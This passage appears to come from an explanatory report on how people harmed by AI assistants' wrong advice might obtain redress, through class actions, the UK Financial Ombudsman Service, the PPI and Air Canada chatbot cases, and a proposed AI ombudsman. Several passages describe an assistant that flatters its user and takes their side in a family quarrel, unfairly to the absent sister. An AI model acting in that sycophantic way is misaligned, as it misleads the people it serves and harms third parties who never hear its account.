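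Lawmakers could extend fixed damages to bad advice, but they would first have to define a violation. If every wrong answer cost $1,000, a developer might stop its assistant from answering questions about refunds, and users would lose a service that is usually helpful. A narrower rule might apply only when a developer knew about a repeated error and failed to correct it within a set time. Users would then have a reason to report errors, because a report would help prove what the developer knew, and the developer would have a reason to read the reports.

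### Do class actions deter companies or mainly pay lawyers?

The argument for class actions is that a company becomes more careful when it has to pay, no matter who receives the money. Apple could not keep any unclaimed part of the $95 million, so the low number of claims saved it nothing. In Shavell's model, class actions can increase the fraction of the harm a company expects to pay for.

They may not increase it enough. *Plaintiffs' Counsel's Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (Briganti, Levis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the $95 million Siri settlement was worth about 10 percent of the damages the plaintiffs could have won. Apple's net profit in its 2024 financial year was about $94 billion, so it earned the amount of the settlement roughly every nine hours.

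In the earlier illustration of Shavell's model, $50,000 of testing reduced the chance of a $3 million harm by ten percentage points. If the harm were certain to lead to a class action that recovered 10 percent of it, the testing would save the developer $30,000 on average, which is still less than the testing costs. If fighting the case would cost the developer another $1 million, the expected saving would rise to $130,000, and the developer would have a reason to do the testing, mainly to avoid its own legal bills.

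Critics object that lawyers benefit far more than the people they represent. In the Siri case, the lawyers asked for 30 percent of the fund, or $28.5 million. *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the judge called this "legally appropriate". The typical claimant received less than the price of a restaurant meal, and 97 percent of eligible people received nothing. In the Google case, Freeman awarded the lawyers $22.7 million, a third of the fund, but gave the four named plaintiffs $5,000 each, half of what they had requested.

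These fees look less excessive given the work involved. Briganti and colleagues reported working 22,240 hours over nearly six years, which would have cost $17.6 million at their normal rates, and they would have earned nothing if they had lost. The lawyers in the Google case had done more than $22 million of work by January 2026, so their fee was close to what they would have charged paying clients. Large fees also persuade lawyers to take cases over $30 losses. The stronger criticism is that both cases took years of expensive work and did little to change the products.

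There is little evidence about how class actions affect companies in general. When the psychiatrist Allen Frances asked Grunschlag whether they had improved corporate behaviour, he said he had a sense they had, "but it is just a sense". Frances believes that a class action may be the only way to make chatbots safer, and credits one with taming the tobacco industry, but the history of tobacco litigation suggests otherwise. The largest tobacco settlement, in 1998, resolved suits by state attorneys general, and two years earlier a federal appeals court had broken up a nationwide class of smokers, partly because state laws differed.

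Grunschlag considers it unlikely that a lawsuit would keep a company from fixing a fault for fear of seeming to admit guilt. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, because that would discourage companies from making them. Fixing a fault also reduces the number of future victims who could sue.

### What courts uncover and settlements hide

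A class action can force a company to hand over information that no complaint database would contain. Apple produced more than 3 million pages of documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned its staff under oath. In February 2024 the court ordered Apple to provide a sample of Siri audio and transcripts. The lawyers could also inspect the software that reviewers had used to grade recordings.

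While negotiating how to take the sample, the lawyers learned that Apple had deleted relevant recordings and transcripts. In May 2024 a magistrate judge ruled that Apple had a duty to preserve them. As a penalty, the judge barred Apple from arguing that the plaintiffs had failed to prove a point if they would have needed the deleted data to prove it. Apple challenged the ruling in August, around the time settlement talks began. The threat of a trial under this restriction may have encouraged Apple to settle, though neither side has said so.

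A similar order could supply the exposure figures that outsiders lack for an error in an AI assistant. A court could require the developer to search a random sample of conversations about refunds and count how many contained the wrong deadline. But the developer would have to keep the conversations, even if it normally deleted them to protect users' privacy. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

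The public may see little of what the lawyers find. The Siri settlement required both sides to return or destroy documents the court had kept secret. They also agreed not to seek publicity and to describe the case neutrally. Papers the court had not sealed remained public, so the dispute over deleted data is known. But a researcher studying how often Siri woke by mistake could not consult Apple's 3 million pages.

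The developer can still learn despite this secrecy, because it already had the documents. Its senior managers may look at them for the first time when preparing for a lawsuit. Other developers whose assistants have the same fault learn much less, and so do customers who might have put pressure on the company.

### The refund and the quarrel in court

The refund error suits a class action better than most bad advice does because the assistant gave everyone the same wrong information. The 100,000 victims also lost money, which is a concrete injury. But a court might have to decide whether each person would have claimed the refund in time if told the right deadline. It would also have to decide whether a warning that the assistant can make mistakes protected the developer. If the users had agreed to arbitration, the court might never reach these questions.

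The table shows what could happen if the case did go ahead. It assumes that lawyers take 30 percent, that contacting users and processing claims costs $100,000, that 3 percent of victims claim, and that nobody receives more than the damages they are owed. All the figures are illustrative.

| | $30 each, paid in full | $30 each, settled for 10% | $1,000 each, settled for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damages | $3 million | $3 million | $100 million |
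| Settlement | $3 million | $300,000 | $10 million |
| Lawyers' share | $900,000 | $90,000 | $3 million |
| Administration | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Available to users | $2 million | $110,000 | $6.9 million |
| Paid to 3,000 claimants | $90,000 | $90,000 | $3 million |
| Left over | $1.91 million | $20,000 | $3.9 million |

The middle case would probably never begin, because $90,000 would pay for little more than 100 hours at the Siri lawyers' average rate of about $790 an hour. The case with fixed damages would easily attract lawyers. In all three cases, 97,000 victims receive nothing, and the leftover money would probably go to a charity.

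A court could improve on this by having the developer search its own records for conversations that contained the wrong deadline. The developer could then send those users the right one, along with a credit or payment they would not have to claim. This would reach many people who never noticed their loss, and some might still be in time to ask the shop for a refund. A settlement could also require the developer to test the assistant on refund questions and publish the error rate, which would address the fault more directly than the Siri settlement did.

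The sisters' quarrel offers almost no grounds for a lawsuit. The sister who used the assistant was pleased with its answer, so she has no reason to sue, and a damaged relationship has no obvious monetary value. Whether the answer was unfair depends on what happened between the two sisters, so a court could not decide that question for thousands of families at once. The other sister has not agreed to arbitration, but she would have to discover the conversation and then persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care.

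Subscribers might still sue if a developer had advertised its assistant as impartial while knowing that it usually took the user's side. They could ask for part of their subscription fees back without proving that any relationship had suffered. To win, they would need evidence of what the developer knew, such as its own sycophancy test results. A developer that had run such tests could be easier to sue than one that had not, unless the law also penalised companies for failing to test.

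## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service and advice from chatbots

A class action begins only if lawyers expect to be paid for it. An ombudsman scheme avoids this problem because an independent body decides individual complaints against companies, at little or no cost to the complainant. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank that gave a customer wrong advice to pay them £30, but the service cannot help someone who got the same advice from ChatGPT.

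### How the Service decides a complaint

Parliament created the Service in 2000 as an alternative to the courts. It covers the firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, authorises to do business. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to dispute a £30 card payment:

1. The customer complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to give its final response.
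2. If the customer is still unhappy, or the eight weeks pass without an answer, they can take the complaint to the Service for free. They normally have six months from the bank's final response to do so.
3. A caseworker collects evidence from both sides and gives an initial assessment. Most cases end here.
4. Either side can reject the assessment and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman considers the law, the regulators' rules and good industry practice, and decides what is fair and reasonable.
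5. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank must obey it. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

The bank also pays the Service a case fee (£650 in 2025/26), even if the Service finds that the bank did nothing wrong. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that each bank's first three cases in a financial year are free. After that, a bank that refuses a £30 refund risks a fee more than 20 times as large, so it has a strong reason to settle.

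Twice a year the Service publishes the number of complaints about each firm that receives more than a few, along with the firm's uphold rate, which is the share of decided complaints in which the Service sided with the customer. The Service is independent and judges these complaints itself, whereas American banks label their own replies to complaints in the CFPB's database. The uphold rate doesn't measure how common harm is, because it leaves out everyone who never complained.

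### How complaints exposed the mis-selling of loan insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. British lenders sold up to 64 million policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Many buyers could never have made a successful claim, for instance because they were self-employed, and some did not know they had bought it.

Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt and other problems, made a formal complaint about PPI to the competition authorities in 2005. In the year to March 2007, the Service received only about 1,800 complaints about PPI, or one for every 35,000 policies that lenders eventually sold. It received about 10,700 the following year and 31,000 the year after that. In that last year it upheld 89 percent of the PPI cases it decided. So high a rate across so many cases could not have come from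 a few careless salespeople.

In July 2008 the Service asked the Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, to deal with PPI across the industry. Lenders stopped selling the most heavily criticised type of policy in 2009, under pressure from the regulator. In 2010 the regulator told firms, in new rules, to look for the causes behind complaints and to consider contacting customers who had not complained. The banks challenged these rules in court and lost in April 2011. By the end of 2019, a few months after the deadline for new claims, firms had paid customers about £38 billion.

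It therefore took about four years from the charity's complaint to stop the worst sales and 14 years to finish most of the compensation. The Service's decisions established in thousands of individual cases that lenders owed their customers money, although others had warned of the problem earlier. The regulator then extended the benefit of those decisions to people who had never complained.

Typical PPI payouts exceeded £1,000, so claims companies could profit by advertising for customers and taking a share of the money. In the year to March 2013 alone, the Service received about 379,000 complaints about PPI. Most dispersed harms don't offer payouts large enough to attract claims companies, which would not run television advertisements to find people who had lost £30.

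Car finance shows that the Service can also help with a harm that customers could not easily see. Some lenders let car dealers raise the interest rate on a customer's loan in return for a larger commission. The FCA discovered the practice through its own research and banned it from January 2021, but lenders kept rejecting complaints about older loans. In January 2024 the Service published decisions upholding two such complaints, and within days the FCA opened a review of the whole market. By October 2025 it was proposing a compensation scheme that it expected to pay customers about £8.2 billion. The two complaints led the FCA to consider compensation for people harmed before the ban, which had already corrected the practice.

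### The reforms of August 2026

Banks have long complained that the Service makes rules for the industry under the guise of deciding individual cases. The UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) concluded that the law needed to change to stop the Service from acting as a "quasi-regulator". A bill to make some of those changes entered Parliament in May 2026.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), published in August, sets out three main reforms. The Service will add a registration stage, so that an investigation starts only when the main evidence is ready. It has wider powers to dismiss complaints without deciding them. Ombudsmen must also judge a firm by the standards that applied when it acted, which the Service describes as clarifying existing practice. The last two reforms took effect on 1 October. The Service planned to test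 registration on fraud cases from the same month, and will write the formal rules after consulting on its fees.

Registration could save time, since cases that arrive without key information take over three weeks longer to reach an initial assessment. It could also discourage people with small losses. The Service resolved more than 225,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, and in over 10 percent of them the customer withdrew or gave up before receiving an assessment. About a quarter of people surveyed said earlier requests for information could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

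The Service had also proposed that it could dismiss a complaint if the customer had suffered no "material" financial loss, distress or inconvenience. Consumer groups objected that a sum that is trivial to one person may matter a lot to another. The Service agreed and removed the word "material" from the part about financial loss, partly out of concern for low-income households. It therefore cannot use this ground to dismiss a complaint just because the customer lost only £30.

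The Service had proposed to stop considering good industry practice, as many firms wanted, but decided to wait for Parliament to settle the question. This change to the standards could affect complaints about AI. Few formal rules cover what a bank's chatbot may tell customers, so if ombudsmen could consider only those rules, they would have less to judge a wrong answer against.

The government's concern about a quasi-regulator also affects what happens after a decision. An ombudsman who upholds 50 complaints about the same chatbot has good evidence of a fault, but requiring a correction from the whole industry would be the FCA's job. The two bodies have started working together more closely on patterns in complaints. TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026) reports that they planned to publish the first of a series of joint reviews of particular types of complaint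 later that year.

### When the advice comes from ChatGPT

If a bank's chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whichever company built the underlying model. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services they buy from others. If the customer gets the same answer from ChatGPT, the Service cannot help. It confirmed in its response to the Mills Review that financial advice from AI platforms falls outside its remit and that people who receive it may have to look for another remedy.

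The gap exists because UK law regulates financial activities rather than technologies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), only authorised businesses may give financial advice, so a general assistant should offer only generic guidance. But when users describe their savings, debts and plans, the assistant may give a reply that closely resembles a personal recommendation.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA, estimates that about 9 million UK adults already ask general-purpose AI apps financial questions. In a survey of 5,026 adults, about 26 percent trusted such tools for financial advice. Two-thirds were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong, but few knew what protection they had. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that, when asked about a case of investment advice from a general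 AI tool, only 40 percent of survey respondents correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress.

According to EconoTimes, 44 percent of younger investors in a separate FCA survey also wrongly believed that the regulator's rules covered financial information from AI. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives the figure as 40 percent. People who wrongly expect compensation may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

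Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose assistants for personal finance within three to six months. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation, or leave things as they are. Mills also pointed to a power that lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to become a fully authorised firm. Even if the government used this power, it might have to extend the Service's remit separately before users could complain to the Service.

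In its October 2026 response, the FCA said it was including six of Mills' seven recommendations in its existing work. It asked AI developers to add clear disclaimers to financial information and advice, but set no deadline. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, who oversees consumer investments at the FCA, said it would not press for new legislation despite the risks.

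Disclaimers could correct people's beliefs about their rights, but they wouldn't compensate anyone or help developers find out which answers were wrong. The experiment with warning banners on a flattering assistant suggests that disclaimers may not make people more careful either.

Some lawyers, including Fatchett in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, question the FCA's view that users of general assistants do not receive regulated advice. If a court ruled that they do, a developer could be breaking the law by giving such advice without authorisation. Its users would still have no right to use the Service, which does not cover advice from unregulated companies.

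### Whether other UK laws fill the gap

The Ada Lovelace Institute and AWO considered three other assistants in their analysis of UK law, besides the one that gives wrong advice about housing and benefits. Smakman describes an assistant that manages someone's purchases and investments badly, a wellbeing assistant that misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse, and a companion that gradually pushes a user towards intolerant political views.

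Strong rules often apply only above a threshold. For example, an assistant counts as a medical device only if the developer intends it for a medical purpose, so a developer can probably avoid the medical device rules by marketing its product as emotional support. A court may also expect users to have taken opportunities to limit their losses, which would weaken the case of someone who simply trusted the assistant. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes a study's conclusion that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection".

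That conclusion rests on lawyers' analysis of hypothetical cases, and judges may be more willing to adapt old rules than the lawyers expect. But judges can only do that once someone brings a case, which is unlikely when only £30 is at stake.

### Whether few complaints mean little harm

The Financial Ombudsman Service reported in the same response that it was receiving "very few complaints" about financial firms' use of AI, even though around three-quarters of UK firms now use it. This could mean that few customers are being harmed. Mills found that firms mostly use AI internally, for work such as writing software and managing data, and that people usually supervise it. A bank that uses AI to summarise its own documents is unlikely to harm many customers.

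The low number is weak evidence, however, because customers often cannot tell that AI was involved. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide the search for redress into four steps: starting the process, finding the right body, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. People can get stuck at the start if they do not know that a company used AI or if the harm becomes clear only later. A customer who gets a wrong answer by email may complain about poor service, and the Ombudsman might never record the complaint as involving AI.

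The number also doesn't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, since the Service has no power to decide complaints about their advice. But debt advisers told Mills about people who had first asked a general assistant for help and been given incorrect information. The advisers then had to steer them back to a safer plan, which can be difficult because people often still believe or act on a false claim after someone has corrected it. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* describes more and more people trusting assistants for financial advice that often lacks nuance. Advisers see only people who seek help, so their accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

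Complaints can also lag behind harm for years, especially when people do not realise they were treated unfairly. The Service received very few complaints about PPI in 2006, when lenders had already sold a large share of the policies.

Complaint numbers also depend on who has to pay. In April 2025 the Service started charging claims companies and other professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. City AM reports that complaints fell to 47,300 in the last three months of 2025, from 68,400 a year earlier. Financial firms' treatment of customers is unlikely to have improved enough in a year to explain a 31 percent fall. The charge probably discouraged many weak complaints, and perhaps some good ones, so the fall is poor evidence of how much harm the firms were doing.

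### Complaints that Australia's ombudsman could not decide

Australia's Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman deals with complaints about phone and internet companies, but people also contact it about other online services. *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ombudsman has received 1,780 complaints about online retailers, marketplaces, search engines and social media since the start of 2023. Losing access to an account was the most common problem, followed by disputes over charges. More than seven in ten complaints were about five companies: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Hubbl, an Australian streaming business.

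The ombudsman had no jurisdiction over any of them. It could record them and point out the gap in the law, but it could not order Meta to restore an account or Apple to refund a charge. No other Australian ombudsman could make a binding decision about them either.

The complaints were also a tiny fraction of the problems people had. Tan cites research by Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre, which found that four in five people had a problem with a digital service in the past year. In a country with more than 20 million adults, that would be at least 16 million people. Most of those problems were probably minor, and people have little reason to complain to a body that cannot help them. Still, the Centre estimated that unresolved problems cost Australians 497 million Australian dollars a year.

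Tan also describes a harm very similar to the refund error. Someone with a small claim asks an AI chatbot for legal help, and it wrongly says they have no case. They give up, nobody discovers the mistake, and no feedback reaches the system that made it. Even a free ombudsman with full legal powers would not hear about this, because the bad advice has persuaded the victim not to complain.

### What happened when an airline's chatbot was wrong

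In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline offered cheaper fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot said customers could apply for the lower fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to another page of the website where the airline ruled out giving the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

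Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small disputes online and is designed for people without lawyers. According to Tan, they first use a tool that asks set questions and gives information based on their answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ruled that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, made up of $651 in damages, $36 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

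Air Canada had suggested that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that companies could be held responsible for what the chatbots on their own websites say.

The order applied to the airline, not to the chatbot's developer, whom the ruling did not identify. If the fault had come from an AI model that other companies also used, the developer would have learned about it only if Air Canada had reported it or someone had read the decision. The case is even less help to a person misled by a general assistant about an airline's policy. The airline could reasonably reply that it had never given the wrong information, and the person would have to pursue the assistant's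 developer instead.

Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer made the case unusually strong. A year before the ruling, Air Canada admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A direct complaint with exact evidence therefore seems to have been enough to start a correction, and the tribunal mainly served to make the airline pay. Someone who had lost only $30 would have had to risk $125 in fees to get the same result.

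### Proposals for an AI or digital ombudsman

Australia's competition regulator recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms in 2019, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2023 that the UK government consider one for AI. Pi and Proctor give a reason to want a body of this kind, though they do not argue for a particular institution. They warn that collecting reports of AI harm remains a "passive exercise" unless the reports lead to prevention and redress. They say redress can include a guarantee that the harm will not happen again, as well as money.

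The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets people take disputes over an online platform's decisions, such as the removal of a post, to an independent certified body, which must decide within 90 days. Tan notes that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has ruled on 1,500 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of them. Platforms must engage with these bodies but do not have to follow their rulings.

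These bodies do not cover advice from AI assistants. The Act has them handle disputes about how platforms moderate users' posts and whether they suspend accounts, which excludes a wrong answer that ChatGPT gives someone in a private conversation. Even if an assistant is built into a social network that the bodies cover, a user could ask them to review the network's decision to remove a post or close an account, but not the assistant's advice.

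An ombudsman for AI advice would need new powers and funding. The UK Service's fee of £650 per case can be far more than the user lost. Charging developers this much for every complaint could lead them to restrict useful free services, and people might complain in bad faith to get a quick settlement. A cheaper scheme could group similar complaints and decide a few test cases. Tan suggests that AI could help sort the many similar cases such a scheme would receive, as long as a person makes the final decision.

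Many leading developers are based in the United States, and a British or Australian ombudsman cannot easily enforce a decision against a company with no local business. But countries can require developers to join an ombudsman scheme as a condition of serving their residents. Tan reports that Australia required global digital platforms, along with banks and telecoms companies, to join an independent dispute scheme for scams by 1 September 2026. A large developer would probably comply to keep its customers, while a small one might ignore the requirement or withdraw from the country.

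Evidence is a harder problem, especially if the user has deleted the conversation. An ombudsman can at least request the developer's records, which a user cannot easily do. Mills argues that people can challenge an AI system's output only if records show what happened and someone understands the system well enough to explain it. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA to make financial firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome. A new ombudsman would need the same explanation from developers.

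Even with a perfect record, a complainant would still have to show what the advice caused. Moffatt could show that a cheaper fare existed and that the airline would have granted it before travel. It is much harder to prove that someone would have chosen a different pension if an assistant had explained the fees more clearly.

### The refund and the quarrel before an ombudsman

Suppose the 100 people who report the refund error can take it to an AI ombudsman who charges developers £650 a case. The developer would first have a chance to settle, and it would almost certainly pay each person their $30 rather than risk £65,000 in fees. The developer could then leave the assistant unchanged, as it could with a database modelled on the CFPB's. Unlike that database, the ombudsman would never receive the cases, so its published figures would not show the error.

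The result would be different if far more people complained. If all 10,000 users who blame the assistant did so, the fees would come to £6.5 million, more than twice the $3 million total that the error cost users. Even if the developer settled every case for $30, it would have to handle thousands of complaints, and correcting the deadline would be cheaper. To get a correction from 100 complaints, the ombudsman could require developers to report settled complaints as well as disputed ones, and to look for other affected users, much as the PPI rules encouraged lenders to do.

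In the quarrel, the lack of a financial loss would not necessarily rule out a complaint. The UK Service can already award compensation for distress and inconvenience when a financial firm treats someone badly, and an AI ombudsman could have the same power. But the user is pleased with the answer and so may not complain, and the sister could not complain under a scheme limited to customers, like the UK Service.

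If the user later regretted the quarrel and complained, the ombudsman would hear from only one sister before deciding whether the assistant's answer had been unfair. The UK Service tries to avoid this. In one example it gives, a man complains about a life insurance policy he holds jointly with a former partner. The Service would probably dismiss his complaint if the partner did not agree to it, partly because the partner might remember the sale differently. An AI ombudsman could avoid the problem by judging only whether the assistant had acknowledged that it knew only one side of the story, which the transcript alone would show.
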